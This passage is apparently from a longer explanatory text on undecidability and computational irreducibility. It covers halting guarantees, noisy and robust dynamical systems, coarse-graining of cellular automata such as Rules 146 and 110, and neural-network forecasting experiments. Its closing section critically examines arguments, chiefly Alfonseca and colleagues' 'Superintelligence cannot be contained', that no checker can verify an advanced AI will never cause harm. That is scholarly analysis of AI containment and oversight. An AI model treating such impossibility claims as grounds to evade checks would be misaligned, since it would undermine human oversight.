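Programmers can also guarantee halting by restricting the language. If the only kind of loop is "repeat this *n* times", with *n* fixed before the loop begins, every program finishes. A type system, which checks a program's structure before it runs, can enforce a similar restriction. Rocq, for example, normally rejects a function that calls itself unless each call works on a smaller part of the input, which ensures that the calls eventually end.

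Programs with this guarantee can still take too long to run. Starting with 1 and replacing the current number *k* with 2<sup>*k*</sup> five times gives 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and a number with 19,729 digits. A program that computes this last number and then counts up to it is certain to finish, but no real computer could run it to the end.

Many questions about such programs are still undecidable. The restricted language can express the program S from the discussion of Rice's theorem, which reports whether *p* has stopped within *n* steps, because S needs only loops of fixed length. If S outputs 0 for "stopped" and 1 otherwise, the earlier argument shows that no method can tell, for every program in the language, whether it outputs 0 on some input. If only inputs below a million matter, one can answer the question by trying them all.

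These languages also can't express every program that always halts. We can number the programs in such a language that take and return a whole number, then define D as the program that, given *k*, runs program *k* on the input *k* and adds 1 to the result. D always halts, but for every *k* its answer differs from program *k*'s, so the language can't express D.

Restricting the language in which an evolving population's genomes are written would guarantee that every generation finishes, but it wouldn't limit the number of generations. The founder described earlier, whose descendants take over the ring if *p* stops, advances *p* by only one step per generation. Its genome could be written in a restricted language, and still no method could forecast in every case whether its descendants would take over.

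### Results about most programs

Another approach is to accept a method that fails on some programs, as long as they are rare. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov proved in 2006 that such a method exists for one common type of Turing machine, whose head starts at the left end of its tape. The share of programs it can settle approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

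The method is to run an *n*-state program for *n* steps. It works for the following reasons:

1. Until the machine returns to a state that it has already used, every instruction it follows is new. In a randomly chosen program, a new instruction is equally likely to send the head left or right.
2. The head therefore moves like a random walk. A random walk that starts at the left end of the tape falls off with probability 1 if it continues long enough.
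3. A machine with very many states is unlikely to return to a used state before this happens.

Most of these programs end because the head falls off the tape, so we learn little about computation from them. The convergence is also slow. By the same reasoning, roughly 15% of 1,000-state programs return to a used state before falling off, and programs need tens of millions of states before that share drops below 1%. The argument fails if the tape has no left end. For that case, Hamkins and Miasnikov prove only that one can decide whether a program halts for at least about 13.5% of programs, those with no instruction to halt.

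Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls this kind of result "an anomaly stealing the result". The same effect occurs in a version of C++ where a program halts immediately unless its first half consists of spaces. Nearly all programs then halt for this trivial reason, although the language can still express everything C++ can.

Valmari also proves that the share of hard cases doesn't disappear in some languages. In these languages, every program has enough longer copies, made by adding unused code, to account for at least some fixed share of all programs of each large size. For any halting test, one can write a program that does the opposite of what the test predicts. Its copies behave the same way, so the test fails on them too. The fixed share may be tiny, and Valmari could not establish whether C++ is one of these languages.

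Whether a typical program finishes depends on the language, even among universal languages. *Generation and analysis of lamplighter programs* (2017) cites a result that almost all programs in the lambda calculus finish, whereas almost all programs in the SKI combinator calculus don't.

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay assume a computable probability distribution over running times and prove that one can compute a time after which a program that is still running has as small a probability of halting as desired. This probability is small because late times are rare under such a distribution. It isn't the share of still-running programs that eventually halt. In their example of eight three-bit programs, two halt at step 1, four halt between steps 8 and 16, and two never halt, so four of the six programs still running at step 5 eventually halt.

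A counting argument proves that the times at which programs of a given length can halt become increasingly sparse. There are about a million 20-bit programs, so at most about a million of the first trillion steps can be halting times. However, a program needs only one halting time, so this sparsity doesn't make any particular program unlikely to halt.

Calude and Stay acknowledge that the choice of distribution is crucial and that their thresholds are impractical. They mention a 3,484-bit program that runs forever if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Their formula gives this program a threshold with more than 2,000 digits.

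In exhaustive studies of small programs, most outcomes appear early. *Program-Size Versus Time Complexity, Speed-Up and Slowdown Phenomena in Small Turing Machines* (2011) ran machines with two states and two symbols on 21 inputs each. More than 63% of the runs halted within 50 steps, and few halted later. For one universal machine, *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* ran every program of up to 84 bits for 100 instructions and proved that those still running would never halt.

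Neither the theorems nor these surveys describe the programs found in an evolving population, because selection favours programs that survive and copy themselves, and these may be extremely rare among programs chosen at random. Software that rewrites itself also starts from code that someone designed, rather than from a randomly chosen program.

### Noise and long-run statistics

Random noise makes it harder to forecast what a process will do next, but it can make the long-run statistics easier to compute. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, consider a system whose state is a point in a bounded region with a fixed number of dimensions. At each step, a computable rule moves the point, and then noise shifts it by a small random amount. They ask what share of its time the system spends in each part of the region over the long run.

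These shares can be uncomputable without noise, even in one dimension, but Braverman and colleagues prove that they are computable for almost every noise level. A system such as Moore's pinball machine stores its memory in the digits of a position, and noise of one part in a thousand scrambles everything beyond about the tenth binary digit. That leaves only about a thousand reliably distinguishable positions along each dimension, so the system no longer has the unlimited memory that universality requires.

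One can therefore divide the region into small cells and calculate the chance of moving from each cell to every other. Suppose there are only two cells, A and B. At each step, a system in A has a 1% chance of moving to B, and a system in B has a 3% chance of moving to A. In the long run the system must move in each direction equally often, so it spends 75% of its time in A and 25% in B (1% of 75 equals 3% of 25).

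The computing time depends on the accuracy required. If the system has a single long-run pattern and its rule is quick to compute, the time grows at most as a fixed power of 1/α, where α is the permitted error. Each extra decimal digit may therefore multiply the time by a constant factor. If the noise follows a bell curve and the rule meets a further condition, the time grows much more slowly for accuracy finer than the noise level, as a fixed power of the number of digits.

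These results don't forecast when a particular event will happen. They also describe a steady state, which an open-ended process may never reach. For example, if a population has at least a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in every generation and can't arise again, its long-run statistics describe only extinction, not what might evolve before then.

Some related results assume that an adversary, rather than random noise, can shift the state slightly at every step. A system is robust if allowing arbitrarily small shifts doesn't change which states it can reach. According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani proved that reachability is decidable for robust systems in several large classes.

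The method runs two searches in parallel. One runs the system and checks whether it reaches the target. The other tries smaller and smaller shifts, looking for a size at which even the adversary couldn't reach the target. In a robust system, one of the searches always succeeds.

For example, let *x* start at 1 and halve at every step. It reaches 1/8 at step 3. It never reaches −1, even if an adversary can shift it by up to 0.1 per step, because it can't fall below −0.2. Reaching 0 is a borderline case. Halving alone never gets *x* there, but an adversary could with shifts of any size, however small, so this instance isn't robust. *Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that undecidability usually comes from borderline cases like this.

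Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, proves that reachability can be PSPACE-complete even if the system is robust to shifts of an easily calculated size. Reachability in such systems is therefore probably slow to decide in general.

Noise does not make every system computable. Braverman and colleagues conjecture that it removes uncomputable behaviour from all systems with a fixed number of dimensions. They point out that an ordinary computer tolerates noise and would be universal with unlimited storage, but each extra piece of storage adds a dimension. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) extends the result on long-run statistics to some systems with infinitely many dimensions, provided they are compact, a mathematical form of boundedness.

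In *Undecidable quantum storage*, Douglas and Mghirbi (November 2026) showed that a question about noisy systems of every size can still be undecidable. They designed a ring of identical sites that stores one quantum bit, with noise affecting every part of the ring. The sites respond to the frequency of local errors, and different ranges of the noise rate correspond to different inputs for a universal Turing machine. If the machine halts on the input set by the noise rate, the ring erases the quantum bit within a time that doesn't depend on the ring's size. If the machine never halts, larger rings can store the bit for longer, without limit.

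Therefore, no algorithm can determine from the noise rate whether making the ring larger will keep extending its storage time. Any ring of fixed size eventually loses the bit. The construction uses extremely small noise rates and assumes noiseless reading and writing of the bit, so it has little relevance to real devices.

### Which kinds of question have answers

In the table, "semi-decidable" means semi-decidable but not decidable. "Decidable but slow" means that the obvious method can take exponentially many steps, though some cases have shortcuts.

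| Question | Kind of process | Status | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does X happen within *T* steps? | Any computable, deterministic process | Decidable | Run it for up to *T* steps |
| Does X happen within *T* steps from any of 2<sup>*n*</sup> starting states? | Any computable, deterministic process | Decidable but slow | Run it from up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> states |
| Does X ever happen? | Deterministic, with *n* bits of memory | Decidable but slow | Run it for up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps |
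| Does X ever happen? | Universal, with unlimited memory | Semi-decidable | Run it, which can confirm only a "yes" |
| Is it true that X never happens? | Universal, with unlimited memory | Undecidable | Look for an invariant or another proof in the particular case |
| Does this exact state ever occur? | Progressive, with a known code that rises at every step | Decidable | Run it until the code reaches or passes that of the state |
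| Does the sum of the cells always stay the same? | Cellular automata | Decidable | Check the rule |
| Does the program halt? | Programs with only fixed-length loops | Decidable | The answer is always "yes" |
| Does the program output 0 on some input? | Always-halting programs with unlimited inputs | Semi-decidable | Try the inputs in turn |
| Does the program halt on every input? | All programs | Undecidable | Look for a proof in the particular case |
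| Does the system ever reach X? | Robust systems in a bounded region | Decidable but slow | Search for X and for a margin that rules it out |
| Is the long-run share of time in a region within a given error of some value? | Noisy systems covered by the 2012 theorems | Decidable, with a small margin for borderline values | Calculate the chances of moving between small cells |
| Does storage time keep growing with size? | The noisy quantum rings, over all sizes | Undecidable | Look for a proof at the particular noise rate |

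## Computer experiments that search for shortcuts

Unlike a conserved total, some summaries of a process change over time but follow a simple rule of their own. Such a summary can provide a shortcut even if nobody has found one for the full process. Researchers have used computers to search for summaries of this kind, and have also tried to skip steps with formula-finding software and neural networks.

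### The condition for a summary

In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reported a systematic attempt to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automata. They gave a fuller account in 2006. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. Choose a summary P, which is a table that assigns a value to each possible block. It must not give every block the same value.
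3. Take every possible arrangement of three neighbouring blocks, run the rule for *N* steps, and record what the middle block becomes.
4. Check whether the summary of the new middle block depends only on the summaries of the three original blocks. If it does, those results form the rule table of a new automaton, B.

Write A<sup>*N*</sup>(*x*) for the row that *x* becomes after *N* steps of the original rule. The condition is then:

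P(A<sup>*N*</sup>(*x*)) = B(P(*x*)) for every row *x*

Running the process and then summarising it must give the same result as summarising it and then running the summary. In *N* steps, nothing outside the three blocks can affect the middle one, so checking 2<sup>3*N*</sup> arrangements covers every possible row. Repeating the argument covers any number of steps, so a successful search proves that the summary is exact.

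Rule 90 is an easy example. Each pair of cells can be summarised as 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and as 0 otherwise. Two steps of Rule 90 on the cells then change the summaries exactly as one step of Rule 90 on the summaries would.

The summary has *N* times fewer cells and needs *N* times fewer steps, so running it takes about *N*<sup>2</sup> times fewer updates, which is only a constant factor. To get a large shortcut, a forecaster needs a summary whose rule is easy to predict.

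### Summaries for 240 of the 256 rules

If a summary can take only the values 0 and 1, there are 14 candidate summaries for blocks of two cells, 254 for blocks of three, 65,534 for blocks of four and more than four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every candidate for blocks of up to four cells.

A second method allows the summary more values. It starts by giving two blocks the same value and each remaining block a different one. If this violates the condition, the method merges the blocks that caused the violation and checks again, until it either finds a valid summary or has merged all the blocks, which makes the summary useless. Trying every pair of blocks as the starting point is guaranteed to find a summary of the given block size if one exists.

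The two methods produced summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror forms, which swap left with right, 0 with 1, or both.

This result does not separate the rules that have shortcuts from those that don't. The exceptions include rule 154, which Wolfram classifies with the rules that produce simple repeating or nested patterns, while the successes include rule 110, which is universal. How much a summary helps depends on what information it keeps.

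### From Rule 146 to Rule 128

Rule 146 has the table 10010010, so a cell becomes 1 only if the pattern above it is 111, 100 or 001. From a random row it produces a disorderly pattern, and Wolfram's classification puts it among the seemingly random rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three and summarised each block as 1 if all three cells were 1, and as 0 otherwise. Here is an example, with 0s on both sides of the cells shown:

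```
          Rule 146                summary
start     010 111 111 111 001     0 1 1 1 0
step 1    100 011 111 110 110
step 2    010 101 111 100 000
step 3    000 000 111 010 000     0 0 1 0 0
```

The summary changes from 01110 to 00100 in one of its own steps. This matches Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 in the previous step.

This always works because Rule 146 produces three 1s in a row only from five 1s in a row. A cell becomes 1 only if the pattern above it is 111, 100 or 001, and the patterns above neighbouring cells overlap. If the first 1 came from 111, the second pattern begins with 11 and must also be 111, and so must the third. If the first 1 came from 100, the second must come from 001, so the third pattern begins with 01, which always gives 0. If the first 1 came from 001, the second pattern begins with 01 and gives 0. By the same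 argument, five 1s come only from seven, and seven only from nine. A block of three cells is therefore 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start.

Rule 128 has a shortcut. A cell is 1 after *t* steps if and only if it and the *t* cells on each side of it were all 1 at the start. We can therefore tell whether any block in Rule 146 will be 111 after three million steps without simulating those steps.

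In a random starting row, a given block is almost never 111 after 30 steps, because that requires 63 particular cells to have all started as 1, which has a probability of about one in nine billion billion. The summary correctly predicts that long runs of 1s will shrink and that no new ones will form. But it leaves out the changing pattern of shorter runs, which makes Rule 146 look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld altered one starting block without changing its summary value of 0. The difference spread through the detailed pattern without limit but never changed the summary.

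### Two summaries of Rule 110

Rule 110 and its mirror forms are the only elementary rules in the study that have been proved universal, so Rule 110 is the most important test. A block of six cells has 64 possible states, but two of them have the same effect on everything that follows, so a summary can merge them and use 63 values. For blocks of 12 cells, a summary can use 1,131 fewer values than the 4,096 possible states, a reduction of about 28%.

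These summaries discard only details that don't affect later behavior. The new automata can therefore still do everything Rule 110 does in the long run, and questions about their future are just as hard to answer.

Another summary of Rule 110 leads to Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step. It assigns 1 to the block 01010 and 0 to every other block of five cells. This works because Rule 110 can never produce 01010, so the block can occur only in the starting row. Its middle 0 would have to come from 111, 100 or 000 in the previous row. With 000, the second cell of the block could not be 1. With 111, a 1 in the second cell would force the first cell to be 1 too. With 100, a 1 in the fourth cell would force the last cell to be 1.

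This guarantee holds for a universal process and doesn't require running it, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether a computation in Rule 110 will finish. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this summary "trivial". They note that impossible blocks can also speed up simulation. With blocks of 21 cells, leaving out the impossible ones reduces the rule table to about 3% of its size. The simulation still has to proceed block by block, so this too saves only a constant factor.

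Israeli and Goldenfeld found a somewhat more informative summary for a universal automaton with 14 states per cell, which Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed in 1987. The design leaves part of the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it in so that cells covered by that part keep their state. The summary then assigns each pair of cells one of four values, which never changes. It shows where three kinds of permanent structure are, but not what the moving parts of the computation are doing.

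One can also construct an example by giving each cell a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. The combined automaton is universal, but a summary that keeps only the digits is easy to predict. However, the digits play no part in the universal computation, so predicting them reveals nothing about it.

The most useful summary in the study is for Rule 184, a simple model of traffic in one lane. Each 1 is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives a summary with three values, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. This summary follows its own exact rule, and a traffic planner could use it. But Rule 184 is one of the simpler rules, so this result does not show that useful summaries exist for universal processes.

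Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that computationally irreducible processes can be predictable if we ask only for coarse information. They count Rule 110 as irreducible because they equate irreducibility with undecidability. They prove that it has a decidable summary even though some questions about it are undecidable. They describe Rule 146 as only potentially irreducible.

### Does every rule have a summary?

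Valid summaries were far more common than Israeli and Goldenfeld had expected. For blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a two-valued summary. A block of two cells has four states, so they compared these rules with automata that have four states per cell and a randomly chosen rule table. Only about one in 16 million of those automata has such a summary.

Their explanation is that a table for large blocks has many entries, all of which follow from the eight entries of the original rule. The table therefore has a very low Kolmogorov complexity for its size, and its regularities make summaries possible. To test this, they generated thousands of automata with rule tables of varying regularity. The share with a two-valued summary approached 100% as the tables became more regular. They conjecture that almost every automaton has a summary if the blocks are large enough,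 and suspect that they found none for the 16 exceptions because they lacked computing power.

Some of the evidence for this conjecture comes from blocks that a rule can never produce, like 01010 in Rule 110. As blocks get longer, more automata have at least one impossible block, and therefore have a summary that leads to Rule 0. But none of the 16 exceptions has an impossible block of any length. In Rule 30, for example, changing the left neighbour always changes the result. To produce any row, we can choose two adjacent cells of the previous row freely and then work out all the cells to their left, one at a time. Every block can therefore appear at any step. Rules 45, 106 and 154 and all the mirror forms have the same property with either the left or the right neighbour. If a summary exists for one of these rules, it must lead to something other than Rule 0.

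Later researchers searched larger blocks. Blocks of seven cells have about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible two-valued summaries, and testing them all at one per millisecond would take about 10<sup>28</sup> years. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) avoided most of this work by building each summary one block at a time and abandoning it at the first contradiction.

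Suppose we want to reduce Rule 196 to Rule 192 using blocks of two cells, and have given 00 the value 0 and 01 the value 1. The blocks 00, 01, 00 then have the values 0, 1, 0, and Rule 192 changes the middle value to 0. But Rule 196 leaves the middle block as 01, whose value is 1. We can therefore reject every assignment that includes those two choices, without deciding on values for 10 and 11. For blocks of four cells, this approach needed about 200 times fewer comparisons than trying every assignment.

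Song and Grochow found every case in which one elementary rule reduces to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They discovered 56 new reductions, all with blocks of five or six. Twenty rules still had no reduction of this kind, including all 16 of the earlier exceptions. The other four are Rules 37, 91, 164 and 218, for which Israeli and Goldenfeld had reported summaries, presumably with larger blocks.

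Krzysztof Magiera and Witold Dzwinel had already reached blocks of seven cells with a different search. According to Song and Grochow, it checks whether a rule has any summary of a given block size, without specifying the rule that the summary should follow. Magiera and Dzwinel's 2015 paper is titled *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found*, but a search that stops at seven cells can't show that a rule is irreducible in Wolfram's sense, because a summary might exist for larger blocks. Song and Grochow say there is still no method for proving that none exists at any size.

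Even such a proof would not rule out every shortcut, because block summaries are only one kind. The formula for Rule 158, for example, doesn't use them. Someone could still find a fast way to compute the centre column of Rule 30 without using blocks.

### Formulas for small Turing machines

In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) looked for a broader class of shortcuts. They recorded what small Turing machines did with small inputs, then used a program to guess what each machine would do with other inputs.

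The main experiment used all 2,985,984 machines with three states, two symbols and a tape that ends on one side. A machine halts if its head falls off that end. Each machine ran on the inputs 0 to 20 for up to 1,000 steps. The approximately 63 million runs took roughly 70 hours of processor time. For every machine, the team recorded the sequences of outputs, running times and amounts of tape used.

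A sequence has a gap wherever the machine did not halt within 1,000 steps. To fill these gaps, Zenil and colleagues used a function in the software Mathematica that looks for a formula behind a sequence of whole numbers. Given 3, 6, 9 and 12, followed by a gap, it finds the formula for multiples of three and fills the gap with 15. The team then ran the machines for longer to check the predictions.

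The team had 1,684 machines to predict after leaving out duplicates that perform the same computation. In the first round, the predictor gave wrong values for 45 machines and missed some values for another 108. They then changed the predictor to concentrate on the later values in each sequence, and checked it against runs of up to two million steps. This time it failed on only eight machines, or 0.47%, and made no wrong predictions. The eight included the slowest machines in the collection, one of which took 894,481,409 steps to halt.

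A larger experiment began with a random sample of 56 million four-state machines. The team kept those whose first outputs matched a function that some smaller machine computes, then selected 30,955 that seemed likely to halt after the time limit on some inputs. The predictor failed on 69 of them, about 0.2%, and gave wrong answers in 40 of these cases.

Most of these machines clearly have shortcuts, at least for the inputs tested. If a machine takes two million steps on input 20 and a formula gives the output immediately, the formula saves nearly all of those steps. However, finding the formula requires first running the machine on smaller inputs, and a match with 21 values doesn't prove that the formula holds for every input.

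The high success rate is weak evidence about universal machines or evolving populations. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that the three-state machines may all be too simple. The selection of four-state machines favoured simple behaviour even more strongly, because each had to match a smaller machine at first.

The failures are also poor examples of irreducibility. The predictor failed on one machine with the outputs 21, 43, 1,367, 2,735, 1,398,111, 2,796,223 and so on. These numbers grow very quickly, but a person can see that every second one is twice the previous number plus one. In another case, the predictor gave a running time of 45,925 steps, but the correct value was 43,739. That is three times the running time for the input two places earlier, plus two, and several previous values had followed the same rule.

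The notation also affects whether the predictor finds a pattern. One machine produces the binary outputs 1, 10, 101, 1010, 10101 and so on, whose digits alternate between 1 and 0. In decimal notation they are 1, 2, 5, 10 and 21, and the predictor found the more complicated formula (−3 − (−1)<sup>*n*</sup> + 2<sup>*n*+2</sup>)/6. Zenil and colleagues report that for several machines the predictor could not find the pattern at all after the outputs were converted to decimal.

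### Neural networks that predict several steps ahead

A neural network can search for shortcuts without a person specifying what kind to look for. In principle, one could train a network on pairs of starting rows and the rows they become many steps later, and let it find any regularity that helps predict the later rows.

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, trained networks to predict one or more steps of Conway's automaton. Even for a single step, the networks learned reliably only when they were much larger than the smallest network that can represent the rule. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) finds that a different activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, removes much of this difficulty. Part of the difficulty therefore came from how the networks learn rather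 than from the rule itself.

A neural network that has learned one step of an automaton can imitate it by feeding each prediction back in as the next input, but it takes as many steps as the automaton does. For example, *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) trained a network on single steps of Rule 110 with rows of 32 cells, then ran it on longer rows. Berkovich, David and Buehler (2025), in *AutomataGPT*, trained a network to forecast many two-dimensional automata and to infer their rules from examples, which is also different from skipping steps.

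Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, tested whether neural networks can predict a later state of an automaton while skipping the steps in between. A transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which does a limited amount of computation. Burtsev gave transformers ten successive rows of an automaton as input and had them predict a later row. The rows had 20 cells, and each cell's next value depended on five cells, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. The test used only rules that were absent from the training data, so the network had to infer the rule from the ten rows.

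The networks needed more layers as the number of steps grew. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) repeated the task with a four-layer transformer and counted a forecast as correct only if the whole row was right. It also trained the same kind of network to write out every intermediate row before the final one.

| Steps ahead | Layers needed, according to Burtsev | Correct rows with four layers | Correct rows when writing out each step |
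|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 95% | over 90% |
| 2 | 4 | 40% | over 90% |
| 3 | 7 | under 25% | over 90% |
| 4 | 10 | under 25% | over 90% |

In *Beyond Memorization*, widening the layers hardly helped. Adding layers improved three-step forecasts up to a depth of about 12, but four-step forecasts stayed poor even with 16 layers. Burtsev had more success at four steps, perhaps because those networks also learned to predict the rows in between and the test scored individual cells rather than whole rows. Burtsev also gave some networks the rule itself, but they still did badly at three and four steps, which suggests that working out the rule was not the main obstacle.

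These results suggest that the networks compute the automaton's steps one after another in their layers, and fail when they run out of layers. Writing out the intermediate rows lets them do more computation, but this is ordinary simulation.

The same work tested chatbots on a version of the task described in words, in which friends around a table raise or lower their hands. With seven friends, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted one round ahead correctly about 72% of the time and four rounds ahead about 69% of the time. The model could work through the rounds in text before answering, so this small decline is not evidence of a shortcut. With 20 friends and a more complicated rule, no model reached 10%. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do much better at the same simulation.

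A failure to skip steps means little without evidence that the network could skip them if a shortcut existed. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, provide a useful comparison. They trained the same type of network separately on the Game of Life and on moving billiard balls. It was a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a prediction. They then compared two ways of using each network to produce eight future frames:

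| How the network produces the frames | Billiards fully correct | Game of Life fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| All eight together | 99.2% | 42.2% |
| One at a time, fixing each before the next | 100% | 99.9% |

A ball's later position follows directly from its present position and velocity, so the network can compute a distant frame without the ones in between. In the Game of Life, the network needs the intermediate frames. Both rows of the table used the same networks and the same number of passes through them, so the difference comes from the order of the computation.

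Guo and Liu also left out some of the frames. The network still produced 99.1% of the sequences correctly when consecutive frames were two steps of Life apart, but it failed on most when they were four steps apart. In the two-step case the network did, in a sense, jump ahead, but each pass goes through eight layers, so it could have applied the rule twice. This resembles the method, described earlier, of combining several steps into one larger rule.

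Such combined rules grow quickly. *Deep tensor networks with matrix product operators* (2022) found this when it trained networks to jump several steps of Rule 30. In one exact representation of a jump of *j* steps, a measure of its size grows as 4<sup>*j*</sup>, reaching about a million for ten steps. This doesn't establish a minimum size, because the trained network for one step was more compact than the exact representation.

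Per-cell accuracy can make these forecasts look better than they are. LifeGPT, a transformer from 2024, learned to predict the Game of Life, and Guo and Liu retrained a version of it on a range of similar rules. Their version predicted 99.8% of cells correctly, but only 64.2% of its eight-step forecasts had no errors. Each forecast covers 512 cells, so even a small error rate per cell leaves many forecasts with at least one error.

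None of these trials found a network that skips a large number of steps in an automaton with no known shortcut. The networks were small, and the tests covered at most a few steps per jump. Most trials used mixtures of many rules, so learning a shortcut that works for only one rule would have improved a network's results very little. A stronger test would train networks on Rule 90 without building in its known shortcuts, and check whether they learn them. If they did, their failure on Rule 30 would be better evidence that it has no shortcut.

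### Rules that mutate

In a 2024 essay, *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, Wolfram used the same simple automata to model evolution. Each organism is a cellular automaton rule, and its body is the pattern that the rule grows from a single cell. In each round, the computer randomly changes one entry in the rule table. It keeps the change if the new pattern eventually dies out and lasts at least as long as the old one.

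Some features of the outcome are easy to predict. The selection rule prevents the lifetime from falling, and long runs of mutations usually produce patterns that live much longer than the first ones. The details are harder to predict. Long periods without improvement end in sudden jumps, and different series of mutations lead to patterns that survive in very different ways.

For small families of rules, Wolfram mapped every possible sequence of accepted mutations. These maps show which patterns evolution can reach, but not which path a random series of mutations will take. Drawing them requires running each rule to measure its lifetime, and setting a time limit, since a pattern that is still growing may or may not die out later.

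Wolfram attributes the unpredictability of the details to computational irreducibility. The simulation illustrates this explanation but doesn't test it. A test would compare running the rules with other ways of forecasting their lifetimes, such as a neural network trained on rule tables. Much of the uncertainty about a particular history also has a simpler cause, the randomness of the mutations.

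### Does irreducibility depend on the level of description?

Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, argues that Wolfram's account of irreducibility is "misleading", because whether a system is complex or predictable depends on the level at which we describe it. The molecules of air in a room move chaotically, but the ideal gas law relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature in one short equation. Sornette concludes that irreducibility is not absolute and reflects "our failure to identify the relevant variables", and cites Israeli and Goldenfeld in support.

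Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection, discussed earlier, is similar and has the same strengths and limits. Rule 146 supports both objections, since it allows a simple, exact forecast even though its details are disorderly. But moving to another level changes the question, just as the gas law gives the pressure in the room but not the position of any molecule.

Not every process has a useful level of description. In their coarse-graining experiments, Israeli and Goldenfeld found an informative summary for a model of traffic, but for Rule 110 they found only summaries that were trivial or as complicated as the original. They say the choice of level depends partly on the observer and partly on the system, since the system determines which summaries follow a rule of their own. For efficient universal machines, the time hierarchy theorem rules out a general shortcut by limiting how fast any method can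 predict the results, whatever variables it uses.

Sornette also points to practical forecasts. Before an ecosystem collapses or a financial bubble bursts, for example, the system often recovers more slowly from small shocks and its fluctuations grow. Forecasters can tell from these signs that a change is approaching, but not exactly when it will come. The essay mentions warnings that Sornette's group issued before the peak of US house prices in 2006 and before falls in the Chinese stock market, but gives no count of false alarms. Such forecasts can be valuable, but they don't bear on irreducibility, because nobody has shown that markets or ecosystems lack shortcuts.

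A change of description can also make a process look harder than it is. Zwirn discusses an argument that takes a game with a known shortcut and rewrites its rules in an equivalent form that appears to have none. Anyone can still use the shortcut by translating the new form back into the old one, playing the game there and translating the result. A process that looks irreducible in one notation might therefore have a shortcut in another, if translating takes less time than running the process.

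## Arguments from computability to the unpredictability of advanced AI

Several papers use undecidability to argue that nobody can predict what an advanced AI system will do, or verify that it is safe. The argument usually runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently advanced AI can carry out any computation that any computer can.
2. No method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do some specified thing, such as cause harm.
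3. Therefore, nobody can determine whether an advanced AI will ever cause harm.

The statement about every program is a theorem if "harm" has a precise definition. But the conclusion about one system follows only if that system is as hard to predict as programs in general, and the argument doesn't show that it is.

### Will it cause harm?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, give the best-known version, which also appeared in a journal in 2021. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program that receives data about the state of the world and acts on its results. They then prove that no method can always tell whether a program will harm people:

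1. Suppose that a checker always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program will cause harm on any given input.
2. Write a program that receives another program *p* and an input *x*, runs *p* on *x*, and then carries out a harmful action that takes a finite time.
3. While *p* is running, it has no contact with the outside world and can't hurt anyone. Harm therefore occurs only if *p* stops.
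4. The checker would reveal whether *p* stops on *x*, for every *p* and *x*. This would solve the halting problem, so the checker can't exist.

The proof is correct, but its hard cases are unusual because each contains an explicit harmful routine, and the only doubt is whether the program will reach it. A cautious judge could reject them all for containing that routine. A real system's code may contain no recognisably harmful routine, which would make it much harder to judge, but the proof doesn't address that difficulty.

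To apply the result to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate every program and that its language includes an instruction to harm people. These assumptions aren't enough, because a machine can run any program without acting on the output. For example, a program could run whatever computation its user supplies and display the output only if it is a whole number. Because this program is universal, no method can determine, for every input, whether it will ever display anything, but we can be certain that it will never display a word.

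Alfonseca and colleagues also say that a checker would have to simulate the machine. But a checker can use an invariant to prove, without running a program, that the program will never do a certain thing. Their machine also takes the state of the world as input. No forecaster knows that state in full, so missing information would limit forecasts of harm even if a perfect checker existed.

Small Turing machines illustrate how hard it can be in practice to determine whether a program will run forever. In 2016, there were about 40 machines with five states that nobody had proved to run forever. Blanchard and colleagues have since settled all of them, but without a general method.

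Alfonseca and colleagues accept that undecidability rarely worries anyone in everyday life. People use their phones with confidence even though nobody has proved that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. The researchers doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because it is harder to make assumptions about systems that learn. They acknowledge that computability theory can't settle whether it would be justified.

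### Does Rice's theorem apply to intelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that we may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, while intelligence may also depend on how the program computes it. For example, if ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people might not have called it intelligent, however good its answers were.

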